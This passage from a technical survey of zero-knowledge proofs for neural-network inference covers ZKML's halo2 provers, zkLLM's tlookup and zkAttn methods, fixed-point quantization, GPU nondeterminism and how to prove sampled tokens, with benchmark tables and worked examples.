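ZKML grew out of work by Kang and colleagues, who in 2022 published the first halo2 proofs for classifiers of full-size photographs. Their MobileNets took between 163 and 2,458 seconds to prove on a cloud server with 1 TB of memory. The fastest proof was about ten times as fast as their estimate for zkCNN. These times exclude the commitment to the weights, which the prover made by hashing them inside the circuit. The hashing took about as much computation as proving the run. With the commitment included, one proof for the smallest MobileNet cost about 17 cents of cloud computing.

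Kang and colleagues laid out their circuits by fixed rules, whereas ZKML searches for a good layout automatically. For each candidate, it simulates the grid to count the rows, then estimates the proving time from how long the machine takes to perform the main cryptographic operations. The search took about three minutes for the largest model, while timing real proofs for every layout would have taken an estimated 12 days.

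Most of the gain comes from having several ways to write each operation. When Chen and colleagues allowed only one, the proving time for a Facebook recommendation model rose from 34 to 860 seconds, which they report as a 24-fold slowdown. The shape of the grid matters less. Fixing the number of columns made proofs up to 2.3 times slower, partly because one row too many doubles the grid's length.

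| Model | Parameters | Machine memory | Prover time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled GPT-2 | 81.3 million | 1 TB | 3,652 seconds | 28 kB |
| Small image generator | 19.5 million | 1 TB | 3,601 seconds | 29 kB |
| Twitter's recommendation model | 48.1 million | 256 GB | 359 seconds | 7 kB |
| MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | 512 GB | 1,226 seconds | 18 kB |
| VGG16, 32 × 32 images | 15.2 million | 256 GB | 637 seconds | 12 kB |
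| ResNet-18, 32 × 32 images | 0.3 million | 256 GB | 53 seconds | 16 kB |

The distilled GPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2, was the only language model that Chen and colleagues could prove with less than 1 TB of memory, and the largest model of any kind. Its proof is very short but took 19 seconds to verify, while the proof for every other model in the table took less than 0.1 seconds.

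The hour of proving appears to cover only one token. Chen and colleagues count 189 million arithmetic operations for GPT-2, including about 94 million multiplications, or little more than one per parameter. Even if an ordinary run on the same machine took a tenth of a second, proving would take more than 36,000 times as long.

The image generator needs about 120 times as many operations as GPT-2 but took the same time to prove. A likely reason is that the image generator uses each weight many times. ZKML can check matrix products with Freivalds' method, which, like sumcheck, saves no work when there is only one token.

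Chen and colleagues also state that ZKML is faster than zkCNN at the same accuracy. In their comparison, ZKML took 53 seconds on a ResNet-18, while zkCNN took 88 seconds on a slightly less accurate VGG16. That comparison is fair for someone who only needs an accurate classifier and can choose the network. But on VGG16, with hardware matched as closely as possible, ZKML took 584 seconds. zkCNN's sumcheck-based prover was therefore more than six times as fast on the same network, and halo2's advantage was the range of models it could handle.

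### The 90-hour figure

Writers describing this period often say that a proof for one word from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model took 90 hours. In *Sparsity-Aware Protocol for ZK-friendly ML Models*, Li, Liang and Dong attribute the figure to "a recent study", citing a blog post titled "Chapter 14: The world's 1st on-chain LLM" by Modulus Labs, the startup behind *The Cost of Intelligence*.

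Li and colleagues name neither the machine nor the proof system used in this early attempt, so the 90-hour figure is weak evidence of how much computation proving requires in general and a poor baseline for measuring later progress. The figure is at least plausible for a general-purpose tool, since scaling ZKML's time for GPT-2 by parameter count gives about 19 hours, roughly a fifth as long. The same scaling gives a memory requirement of roughly 9 to 19 TB, so the 90-hour proof is unlikely to have been a single halo2 circuit on an ordinary server.

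### Why memory ran out first

For GPT-2, ZKML used a grid of 2<sup>25</sup> rows and 13 columns, or about 436 million cells. At 32 bytes per cell, the grid itself would take up 14 GB. This is far more than the 81 MB that the weights need as 8-bit integers, because even a small integer occupies a full field element and the grid also holds the intermediate results.

The rest of the memory goes to the prover's work on the grid. Halo2 treats each column as a polynomial and combines the constraints from all the columns into one equation. To do this, the prover evaluates the columns at more points than they have rows, four times as many if the most complex constraint has degree 5. Each lookup constraint adds the equivalent of three more columns. Selectors and tables also need their own columns, and the prover must hold much of this data in memory at once.

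In the small CNNs that Akor and colleagues tested, EZKL used about 10 kB of memory per constraint, some 300 times the size of a field element. Wang (2026) estimates in *NanoZK* that a single circuit for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, has more than a billion constraints. As a rough estimate, that circuit would need more than 10 TB of memory at the same rate.

Llama-2-7B has about 86 times as many parameters as the distilled GPT-2. Scaling ZKML's results by that factor gives a proving time of about 87 hours for one token and a memory requirement of roughly 45 to 90 TB, assuming that GPT-2 needed between 512 GB and 1 TB. These estimates are rough, since Twitter's model has more than half as many parameters as GPT-2 but took a tenth of the time. An auditor might wait four days for an important proof, and faster processors would shorten the wait, but a prover without enough memory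 cannot finish.

Most of this memory is needed because the whole model goes into one circuit. An ordinary run can discard a layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but a halo2 prover needs every layer in the grid at once. Wang instead proves each layer separately and uses commitments to show that the output of one is the input of the next. This divides the peak memory by the number of layers, though the prover still has to do the work for all of them. In 2025, *ZKTorch* presented a compiler that combines many small proofs and can handle Llama-2-7B. According to *DiFR* (2025), proving that model with the compiler took about 44 minutes per token.

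## The first proofs for models of 13 billion parameters, 2024

In April 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang at the University of Waterloo published *zkLLM*, a prover that used sumcheck for matrix products and a new lookup argument for the functions that zkCNN could not handle. They reported a proof for one forward pass of Llama-2-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, over 2,048 tokens. The proof took 803 seconds (a little over 13 minutes) to generate on a single data-center GPU and was 188 kB long. The largest language model that Chen and colleagues had proved with ZKML had only 81 million parameters.

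zkLLM has two new components. tlookup is a lookup argument for large arrays of numbers, and zkAttn uses it to prove the attention step.

### tlookup

Suppose the prover has a secret list *S* = (2, 3, 2, 0) and wants to show that every value appears in the public table *T* = (0, 1, 2, 3). It counts how often each table entry occurs in the list, which gives *m* = (1, 0, 2, 1). If every value is in the table, then

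∑<sub>*i*</sub> 1/(*X* + *S*<sub>*i*</sub>) = ∑<sub>*j*</sub> *m*<sub>*j*</sub>/(*X* + *T*<sub>*j*</sub>)

for every *X* that doesn't make a denominator zero. In the example, both sides are 1/*X* + 2/(*X* + 2) + 1/(*X* + 3), because the right-hand side only groups equal terms together. If the list contained a 5 instead of the 3, the left-hand side would include 1/(*X* + 5). No fraction on the right has that denominator, so no choice of counts could make the two sides equal for every *X*. Ulrich Haböck published this identity in 2022, and Sun and colleagues built a sumcheck protocol around it.

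1. The prover commits to *S* and *m*.
2. The verifier picks a random value β for *X*, say 4.
3. The prover computes 1/(4 + *S*<sub>*i*</sub>) for each secret value, which gives 1/6, 1/7, 1/6 and 1/4. It does the same for the table, which gives 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7, and commits to both lists.
4. One sumcheck shows that every inverse is correct (for example, that 1/6 times 4 + 2 is 1) and that the two sums agree. Here both are 61/84.

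These fractions are ordinary elements of a finite field. Modulo 1,009, for instance, 1/6 is 841, because 6 × 841 leaves a remainder of 1.

The prover has to commit to the counts before it learns β. With a 5 in place of the 3, the left-hand sum at β = 4 is 25/36, and a prover who knew β could match it by setting the first count to 25/9 and the others to 0. Counts fixed in advance can match a false list only at fewer values of β than the combined length of the list and the table. zkLLM's field has more than 10<sup>76</sup> elements, so the chance that β is one of those values is negligible even for lists with billions of values.

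To prove a function such as ReLU, the prover must show that each input and output form a pair in the table. The verifier picks another random number α, and both parties replace each pair (*x*, *y*) with the single number *x* + α*y*. With α = 100, the correct ReLU pair (3, 3) becomes 303. The false pair (−1, 5) becomes 499, which the table doesn't contain.

A GPU has thousands of small processors and is fastest when they can all work independently. Sun and colleagues describe earlier lookup arguments as inherently sequential. Plookup, an influential design from 2020, sorts the values and builds a running product in which each entry depends on the one before. halo2's lookups use a similar product. In tlookup, each inverse depends on only one secret value, so the GPU can compute many at once. It can also divide each sumcheck round among its processors, because the round combines entries in separate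 pairs.

The prover's work grows in proportion to the length of the list, as long as the list has at least as many entries as the table. Language models easily meet this condition. In a pass over 2,048 tokens, a single attention head (one of the parallel comparisons in a layer) produces 4.2 million scores, 64 times the 65,536 rows in one of zkLLM's tables.

Sun and colleagues also split numbers to keep the tables short. The prover has to scale down the result of a multiplication before applying the activation function. A single table for scaling and ReLU together might need 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.3 billion) rows. zkLLM instead splits the value into a quotient and a remainder and looks them up separately, which takes two tables of 2<sup>16</sup> rows each.

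### zkAttn

Softmax is harder to prove than ReLU because each output depends on a whole row of scores. ZKML has to find the largest score in the row and divide by a total, but zkAttn does neither.

Take a row with the scores 2, 1 and 0, leaving out the constant by which attention divides them.

1. A sumcheck proves the matrix product that produced the scores.
2. The prover subtracts the same number from every score, which does not change the result of softmax. It chooses ln(e<sup>2</sup> + e<sup>1</sup> + e<sup>0</sup>), or about 2.41, so the shifted scores are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Their exponentials add up to 1, so they are already the proportions that softmax should give.
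3. The prover splits each shifted score into digits. Ignoring the sign, 1.41 becomes 1, 4 tenths and 1 hundredth.
4. It looks up the exponential for each digit: e<sup>−1</sup> = 0.368, e<sup>−0.4</sup> = 0.670 and e<sup>−0.01</sup> = 0.990.
5. It multiplies these to get e<sup>−1.41</sup> = 0.244, and proves the multiplication.
6. It adds up the row. The sum is 0.664 + 0.244 + 0.090 = 0.998, and a lookup shows that this is close enough to 1.
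7. Another sumcheck proves the matrix product that mixes information from the tokens in these proportions.

The verifier doesn't check the logarithm in step 2, which would take a lot of computation to prove. The check is unnecessary because a wrong shift changes the row sum. If the prover subtracted 2 instead of 2.41, for example, the exponentials would add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

Splitting the scores into digits makes the tables short enough to use. In the example, a single table covering every value from 0.00 to 9.99 would have 1,000 rows, while three single-digit tables have 30 rows in total. The reduction is far larger in zkLLM, where each score has 64 fractional bits after two rounds of multiplication, plus 16 bits for the whole-number part. A single table of all 80-bit values would have about 10<sup>24</sup> rows. zkLLM uses five digits with 65,536 possible values each, so its five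 tables have 327,680 rows in total.

Three of the five digits are so small that together they change a score by less than 2<sup>−16</sup>. zkLLM treats the exponentials of these three as 1 and only checks that the digits are valid. The other two digits need tables of exponentials.

Representing each score in binary digits, as in zkCNN, would take 80 values instead of five. The reduction in computation is less than sixteenfold, because each lookup also requires commitments to inverses, and committing to a large field element takes more work than committing to a 0 or a 1.

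More digits would shorten the tables further but add rounding errors, because the prover rounds all the exponentials before multiplying them. Sun and colleagues show that the total error in a row is at most proportional to *k*(*n*/θ)<sup>1/(*k*+1)</sup>, where *k* is the number of digits with their own table of exponentials, *n* is the length of the row, and θ is the integer that represents a proportion of 1. With *k* = 2, doubling the length of the text raises this bound by about a quarter.

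They chose settings that keep the error at about 1%, which they compare to the rounding error of the 16-bit numbers that language models usually use. The verifier must accept row sums that are off by up to the bound. A dishonest prover could therefore scale all the proportions in a row up or down slightly without being caught, but it could not change their ratios this way.

The same method covers the activation functions in modern language models. Many of these use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), which is the first output of softmax on the scores *z* and 0. For normalization, zkLLM scales the value down with one lookup and finds the inverse square root with another.

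### The measurements

Sun and colleagues tested zkLLM on Llama 2 and on OPT, an older family of open models from Meta. They used one Nvidia A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory, 12 processor cores and 124.5 GB of system memory. The inputs were 2,048-token samples from C4, a large collection of web text.

| Model | Commitment time | Prover time | Proof size | Verification time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
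| OPT-125M | 11.8 seconds | 73.9 seconds | 141 kB | 0.34 seconds | 1.9 GB |
| OPT-350M | 33.1 seconds | 111 seconds | 144 kB | 0.59 seconds | 2.4 GB |
| OPT-1.3B | 127 seconds | 221 seconds | 147 kB | 0.90 seconds | 3.7 GB |
| OPT-2.7B | 273 seconds | 352 seconds | 152 kB | 1.41 seconds | 6.6 GB |
| OPT-6.7B | 654 seconds | 548 seconds | 157 kB | 2.08 seconds | 15.0 GB |
| OPT-13B | 1,270 seconds | 713 seconds | 160 kB | 3.71 seconds | 22.9 GB |
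| Llama-2-7B | 531 seconds | 620 seconds | 183 kB | 2.36 seconds | 15.5 GB |
| Llama-2-13B | 986 seconds | 803 seconds | 188 kB | 3.95 seconds | 23.1 GB |

The paper's headline figures of under 15 minutes and under 200 kB for 13 billion parameters exclude the one-time commitment, which takes up to 21 minutes and produces a file of up to 11 MB.

The largest OPT model has about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. Commitment time grows by about the same factor, since the prover has to process every weight, but prover time grows less than tenfold. Sun and colleagues attribute the slower growth to the intermediate results, which grow more slowly than the weights, and to the GPU's greater efficiency on large arrays.

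Memory use is the biggest change from the halo2 provers. Scaling up ZKML's results gave an estimate of 45 to 90 TB for Llama-2-7B, while zkLLM needed 15.5 GB. zkLLM's published code proves one part of a layer at a time and keeps intermediate results in files, so the whole model never has to be in memory at once.

The change to integers barely affected accuracy. Sun and colleagues measured accuracy by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity rose from 26.56 to 26.65 for the smallest OPT model and from 6.520 to 6.528 for Llama-2-13B.

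Sun and colleagues also claim a roughly 50-fold speedup over an earlier halo2-based prover on the same hardware, but this figure is uncertain. They state that the older prover ran out of memory on models larger than the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, and that they estimated its times for those models. Even the time for the 1.5-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be a direct measurement, because Chen and colleagues had used a machine with 1 TB of memory, about eight times as much as zkLLM's test machine had, for a GPT-2 with only 81 million parameters.

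Outside tests on GPT-2 support a large speedup. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, reports that zkLLM took 15.8 seconds on an A100, while ZKML took 4,026 seconds on a server with a 16-core processor. zkLLM was about 255 times as fast, though much of the difference comes from the GPU. zkLLM's proof was larger, at 126 kB compared with 7.8 kB for ZKML.

The GPT-2 result also suggests that short inputs don't save much proving time. Qu and colleagues used 32 tokens in their own tests. If they gave zkLLM the same input, then OPT-125M, which is about the same size as the smallest GPT-2, took less than five times as long to prove as GPT-2 did, with 64 times as many tokens. For long texts, attention takes longer to prove than the rest of the model, since doubling the length quadruples the number of attention scores.

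Sun and colleagues give no time for an ordinary run, so zkLLM's overhead can only be estimated. Running 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 53 trillion arithmetic operations. Qu and colleagues put the A100's peak speed at 312 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, the ordinary run would take about a third of a second, and zkLLM's overhead would be about 2,400 times.

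### One pass is not one token

Some later papers make zkLLM look much slower than it is. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token reply from Llama-2-13B would need 23 days for commitments and 18 days for proving. The estimate comes from multiplying the commitment time of 986 seconds and the prover time of 803 seconds by 2,000, as if the prover had to repeat both for every token.

The owner commits once, and a single pass covers 2,048 tokens. If the prompt and reply fit within that length, proving takes about 13 minutes instead of 18 days. The project's own page, University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, may have added to the confusion by giving the time as 15 minutes "per inference", which could mean a pass, a token or a whole reply.

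### Does zkLLM prove the whole computation?

Sun and colleagues state that zkLLM proves "the entire inference process", and others have accepted this. Peng and colleagues call it a milestone that took zkML beyond image classifiers. But developers of later provers dispute that it covers the whole process. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, write that zkLLM covers only "specific components of the inference pipeline, such as Softmax". Qu and colleagues say it focuses on the attention layer.

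Both groups were presenting competing systems, and six of *DeepProve*'s ten authors work at Lagrange Labs, the company that develops it. The groups' description of Sun and colleagues' work is too narrow. The paper gives methods for matrix products, activation functions and normalization as well as attention, and the code implements them. The code's notes list the commands for proving a layer of Llama 2. These cover both normalizations, the attention step, the feed-forward block (which holds most of the weights) and the two skip connections, which add a block's input to its output.

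However, the objection is right about the two ends of the model. The listed commands take one file of vectors and produce another. None of them turns the prompt's tokens into the first vectors, computes the scores for the next token or chooses that token. The paper doesn't explain how to prove the choice of a token either. Running these commands for every layer therefore shows only that the committed layers turned one set of vectors into another. A dishonest provider could make a valid proof of this and still send the customer unrelated text.

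Filling this gap would probably add little to the proving time. In Llama-2-7B, the matrix that produces the final scores has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the model, and zkLLM's sumcheck can already prove matrix products. Choosing the highest-scoring token requires comparing 32,000 scores at every position, or about 66 million comparisons for 2,048 tokens, which is also small next to the model's roughly 4 billion attention scores. The published times are therefore reasonable estimates for a complete proof, even though the code does not produce one.

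According to their notes, Sun and colleagues got those times mainly from an earlier version of the code, which measured each component separately. They later rewrote it to show all the components working together. The public version also lacks an optimization that combines work across layers to shorten the proof and speed up verification. They used this optimization in their measurements, so someone who runs the public code should expect a longer proof and slower verification than the paper reports.

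The code is also not ready for use between two parties who distrust each other. It runs the prover and the verifier in the same program, and nobody has audited its security. The protocol is interactive, so the verifier has to supply random values while the prover works. The paper's privacy guarantee assumes that the verifier picks those values at random, follows the other rules, and only tries to learn what it can from the answers, but a rival in a negotiation might break the rules. Deriving the random values from a hash would remove this assumption, but Sun and colleagues warn that it would require a systematic redesign.

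### The 2026 measurement

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) compared zkLLM with their own verification method. They ran zkLLM's public code on Llama-2-7B, using an Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card from 2020. Their figures for zkLLM appear below next to the original ones.

| Llama-2-7B | Sun and colleagues, 2024 | Anchuri and colleagues, 2026 |
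|---|---|---|
| GPU | A100 | RTX 3090 |
| Prover time | 620 seconds | 388.3 seconds |
| Proof size | 183 kB | 183 kB |
| Verification time | 2.36 seconds | 2.36 seconds |

Only the prover time is clearly a new measurement. Anchuri and colleagues say they took the proof size from the original paper. They present the verification time as their own result, but it matches the original paper's figure to the hundredth of a second despite different hardware, so they probably copied it too.

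Surprisingly, a consumer card took 37% less time than an A100. The rewritten code may be faster, and the RTX 3090 is not much slower than the A100 at the integer arithmetic that proofs use. The input may also have been shorter. Anchuri and colleagues do not give its length for zkLLM, but they tested their own method on arrays with 64 rows, which suggests 64 tokens. If they gave zkLLM the same input, the result is weak evidence of its speed on 2,048 tokens.

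Their own method takes milliseconds because the prover reveals only a random sample of the model's intermediate values and weights for the verifier to check. It therefore isn't zero-knowledge, and it offers weaker protection against cheating. They reported a faster time for zkLLM than the original paper did, even though a slower one would have made their own method look better. This is some evidence that they did not choose the test to put zkLLM at a disadvantage.

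## Replacing floating-point numbers with integers

Language models normally run on floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Arithmetic in a finite field is exact. In the integers modulo 1,009, for example, 1/3 is exactly 673. A finite field also has no notion of closeness between elements, so approximating 1/3 as 0.333 has no direct equivalent. Provers therefore work on an integer version of the model, which behaves slightly differently from the original.

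### Why provers don't copy the GPU's rounding

A GPU rounds throughout a calculation, so the result depends on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the next number that can be represented after 256 is 258. So 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) is 258.

A prover could in principle reproduce this rounding with extra equations, because the rules are known. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of the intermediate results that a language model produces on several Nvidia GPUs. On the A100, the matrix hardware adds eight products at a time to a running total and cuts off the bits that don't fit in a 26-bit window.

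Floating-point arithmetic is hard to prove because it rounds so often. Multiplying the two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the sumcheck example takes 69 billion products, so an A100 would round about 8.6 billion times, and the prover would have to show that each rounding was correct. This would lose the benefit of sumcheck, which lets the prover skip the individual products. With integers, the sums are exact, and the prover only has to round the 17 million entries of the final matrix.

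### One dot product in fixed point

Fixed-point arithmetic stores each number as a whole number of small units. With a unit of 0.01, or a scale factor of 100, the number 1.37 becomes 137. Provers usually use a power of two as the scale factor, but decimals are easier to follow.

Suppose a neuron has the inputs 1.37 and −0.52 and the weights 0.84 and 0.25. The exact dot product is 1.0208.

1. The prover multiplies everything by 100, which gives the inputs 137 and −52 and the weights 84 and 25.
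2. It computes 137 × 84 − 52 × 25 = 10,208 without any rounding.
3. Inputs and weights each had a scale of 100, so this result has a scale of 10,000. The prover divides by 100 to get back to the original scale, which gives a quotient *q* = 102 and a remainder *r* = 8.
4. It passes 102, which stands for 1.02, to the next layer.

Without the rescaling in step 3, the numbers would eventually exceed the prime and wrap around.

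To prove the rescaling, the prover shows that 10,208 = 100*q* + *r*. A dishonest prover could also satisfy this equation with *q* = 500 and *r* = −39,792, so the prover adds a range check showing that *r* is between 0 and 99. This check is not enough, because the arithmetic wraps around at a prime. If the prime is 1,000,003, then *q* = 670,104 and *r* = 9 also satisfy the equation, and the next layer would receive 6,701.04 instead of 1.02.

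A second range check, which limits *q* to values from −5,000 to 4,999, prevents this. The two ranges allow exactly a million pairs of *q* and *r*, and each pair gives a different value modulo 1,000,003, so only the correct pair passes.

Choosing a scale involves a trade-off between precision and range. In this example, a factor of 1,000 would make the rounding error ten times smaller, but *q* could take only 1,000 values, so the neuron's output would have to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Real provers use larger primes, but then the length of the lookup tables limits the range.

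### The formats and their accuracy

The halo2 tools and zkLLM use fixed-point numbers much as in this example. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* also converts the constants in softmax and the coefficients that encode each token's position.

NanoZK, the layer-by-layer prover, uses tables with 65,536 entries for the nonlinear functions. For the exponential in softmax, the table covers inputs from −8 to 8 in steps of about 0.00024. Wang measured the average relative error at 0.026% for GELU, GPT-2's activation function, and 0.003% for the inverse square root in normalization. In a small 12-layer transformer, using the tables in all 12 layers instead of one made the error only 2.8 times as large.

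| System | Numbers in the proof | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ZKML, 2024 | Fixed point with lookup tables | under 0.5%, as cited by Wang |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Fixed point with 16-bit tables | 0.3% for the smallest OPT model, 0.1% for Llama-2-13B |
| NanoZK, 2026 | Fixed point with 16-bit tables | under 0.0001 |
| zkAgent, 2026 | Integers with scales set by the weights | – |
| Attestable, August 2026 | 8-bit integers for matrix products, floating point elsewhere | – |
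| FlashProve, November 2026 | 4-bit weights, integer arithmetic | – |

Sun and colleagues measured the losses for zkLLM, and Wang measured them for NanoZK on three models and two collections of text. Wang's test mainly concerns the tables, so it is weaker evidence about rounding weights. It also uses larger models than Wang has proved with NanoZK. Wang generated proofs for complete layers only up to a width of 128, and the smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768.

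Wang's comparison with earlier systems wrongly lists zkLLM's tables as 8-bit and says NanoZK's have 256 times as many entries. Both systems' tables have 65,536 rows, so the difference in perplexity must have another cause, such as the models tested or the rounding outside the tables.

The sources for the three newest systems, zkAgent, Attestable and FlashProve, give speeds but no accuracy figures. These sources are the abstract of *zkAgent*, noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, which reviews Attestable's published numbers, and Pogorelec's report on FlashProve. The missing figures matter more for these systems than for NanoZK, because 4-bit and 8-bit numbers are much coarser than 16-bit ones.

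### Scales that depend on the input

With only 8 bits, the choice of scale has a large effect on accuracy. Many serving systems use dynamic quantization, which sets the scale from the largest value in the data being processed. This can cause a problem when the model generates a reply one token at a time but the prover processes the whole reply in a single pass, because the two may use different scales.

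Suppose the integers run from −127 to 127 and the largest value is 1.27. The unit is then 0.01, and a value of 0.84 becomes 84. If a later token produces a value of 12.7 and all the tokens in the proof share one scale, the unit becomes 0.1, and the same 0.84 becomes 8, which stands for 0.8. The model may then rank a different word first at the earlier position, in which case an honest provider can't prove the reply it sent. A dishonest provider could exploit this by adding text at the end to change the scores of earlier tokens.

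*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a prover for the transcripts of AI agents, avoids this by setting the scales from the weights alone. This works because normalization limits the length of the vectors that enter a matrix product. If a vector has length 10 and a column of weights has length 2, their dot product can't exceed 20, whatever the input. Every input then fits the range, so an honest prover can always produce a proof. The drawback is that most values are far below the worst case. If typical values stay below 1 in a range that extends to 20, they use only a twentieth of the available integers.

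noze quotes Attestable as saying that it dynamically quantizes matrix products to 8-bit integers and proves all the nonlinear functions in floating point. Floating point is more practical for the nonlinear functions than for matrix products because the model applies those functions once per value instead of once per multiplication. Dynamic scales are safe if each token has its own, since later tokens can't change it, but the prover must also prove that it chose each scale correctly. As of August 2026, Attestable had not named its proof system, so outsiders couldn't check how it did this.

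*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve proves the public 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick. Memory is a likely reason for this choice. At 4 bits each, 400 billion weights take up 200 GB, which fits in the 290 GB of host memory the prover needs. At 8 bits, they would take up 400 GB.

### What the buyer gets

The proof applies to the integer model, so a buyer who wants to know which model produced a reply needs the provider either to serve that model or to show that the served model behaves the same way.

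FlashProve's published overhead compares proofs for the 4-bit model with ordinary runs in an 8-bit floating-point format. That is a reasonable way to measure overhead, but a provider could not simply send customers the 8-bit model's replies with proofs from the 4-bit one. If the proof has to show that every token was the one the 4-bit model ranked highest, it cannot be produced for a reply in which even one token was not.

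A compressed model is likely to pick a different token from the original somewhere in a long reply. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a guide to running that model on ordinary hardware, reports that a version compressed to about 1 bit per weight has the same most likely token as the original 88.2% of the time. If disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match about 4 times in a million. A 4-bit version should agree much more often, but even at 99.9% agreement, only 61% of 500-token replies would match.

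The provider can avoid the mismatch by generating the reply with the integer model. An evaluator then has to test that version too, because results for the original model may not apply to it. Perplexity is an average over many tokens, so it can hide changes in individual decisions. If a negotiating agent gives nearly equal scores to accepting and refusing an offer, it may accept in one format and refuse in the other, even though its perplexity is almost the same.

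The buyer also has to trust the rounding rules. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve's developers don't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

### Why the same prompt gives different replies

Ordinary servers can give different replies to the same prompt even when the number format stays the same. According to *The Unseen Variable*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different replies, although the software was set to always pick the most likely token.

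Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that this variation comes from batching. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The GPU software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so one customer's reply can depend on how many others are using the server. The variation is often blamed on a GPU's parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but this is mostly wrong, since multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time. Willison (2025) quotes the company's observation that batching causes the same variation on servers without GPUs.

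*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* notes that splitting a model across a different number of GPUs can also change its replies. Prefix caching, in which a server saves its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it, can change them too. Voss (2026), in *Quantization's 75% Output Divergence Threatens LLM Trust*, reports on a study by Aditi Patodiya in which caching changed 36.2% of outputs when AI agents used tools, and 75.0% when the model had 4-bit weights. Turning the cache off made the outputs identical again.

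Four-bit weights don't solve the problem because many servers convert them back to floating point before multiplying. Cankaya found that some of these conversion routines were the only source of true randomness in the tests, because the processors running them added their results in whatever order they finished.

Cankaya also ranked the causes by the size of their effect. The number format had the largest effect, followed by the software for the attention step and the type of GPU. Batch size had one of the smallest. So a provider that fixes the batching problem but serves a different format from the one it proves still has the larger discrepancy.

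### What reproducibility costs

Thinking Machines rewrote the GPU routines so that they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 replies to the test prompt were then identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on these routines to add a deterministic mode to SGLang, a widely used serving program.

Estimates of the slowdown from deterministic software vary. In one test, Thinking Machines Lab measured 26 seconds for the standard software, 55 seconds for a first deterministic version and 42 seconds after improving the attention routine. The improved version served 38% fewer tokens per second than the standard software. Cankaya puts the loss at about 20%, but that figure seems to come from a passage about a single routine, so it probably understates the loss for the whole model at the time. Thinking Machines has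 since reportedly reduced the slowdown to about 5% in its own training runs, and Cankaya cites a later DeepSeek report that describes the overhead as minimal.

These costs are much smaller than FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94, but they apply to every reply, whether or not anyone asks for a proof. If a provider proves one reply in 1,000 at an overhead of 80, the proofs add 8% to its computing costs. A 20% loss of throughput would then cost the provider more than the proofs.

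Cankaya proposes an alternative with less overhead for auditors who can rerun the model. The provider uses unmodified software and records the batch size for each pass, and the auditor repeats the calculation with the same settings. This doesn't help a prover that works with integers, because the prover still has to reproduce the GPU's rounding.

Computing the matrix products in integers instead of floating-point numbers gives the same result regardless of the order in which the GPU adds the terms. A dot product of 5,000 pairs of 8-bit numbers is at most about 81 million, which fits easily in the 32-bit integers that GPUs can add exactly. The provider must still specify how the nonlinear functions round.

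A more lenient proof could accept any token whose score is close to the highest. But wherever two tokens had close scores, a dishonest provider could choose between them, and ten such choices in a reply would allow up to 1,024 different versions. Cankaya warns that a provider could use this kind of freedom to hide messages in its outputs.

### Proving a random choice

Greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, is the simplest method to prove because the prover only has to show that no other score is higher. DeepProve, by Gailly and colleagues, proves the choice of token this way.

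Most chatbots instead pick each token at random, with probabilities given by softmax. A temperature setting controls how often they pick less likely tokens. Unsloth notes that DeepSeek recommends running V4.1-Flash at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A proof limited to greedy decoding doesn't cover the model at that setting.

Suppose a negotiating agent gives "accept" a probability of 0.5, "refuse" 0.3 and "wait" 0.2. The server draws a random number between 0 and 1. Numbers below 0.5 mean "accept", those from 0.5 to 0.8 mean "refuse", and the rest mean "wait". If the number is 0.62, the prover has to show that the probabilities are correct and, with two range checks, that 0.62 lies between 0.5 and 0.8.

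This adds little work. The prover needs one exponential for each possible token at each position, far fewer than the attention steps already require.

Showing that the number was random is harder. A provider that could choose the number would pick 0.1 whenever it wanted the agent to accept, and the proof would still be valid. The two parties can prevent this by generating the number together.

1. Before seeing the prompt, the provider commits to a secret random seed.
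2. The verifier sends the prompt and a random number of its own.
3. For each token, the provider hashes the seed, the verifier's number and the token's position, and uses the result as the random number.
4. After the reply, the provider reveals the seed, and the verifier recomputes the hashes.

Neither side can steer the result, as long as the provider can't start over. In the example, a provider that wanted a refusal and could secretly retry ten times would get one with 97% probability. The verifier must therefore insist on a reply for every seed the provider commits to, and treat a claimed crash or lost connection as a possible retry.

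## From one token to whole answers and agent transcripts, 2025 to mid-2026

At USENIX Security in August 2025, Qu and colleagues presented zkGPT, which proved one run of GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds without a GPU, compared with more than an hour for ZKML. But each run produces only one new token, so proving a 500-token answer this way would take 500 proofs and at least three hours. In 2026, zkAgent and DeepProve avoided most of that work by proving a whole answer in one pass. Other groups split the proof of a large model into many smaller proofs that would each fit in memory, then merged them.

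### zkGPT

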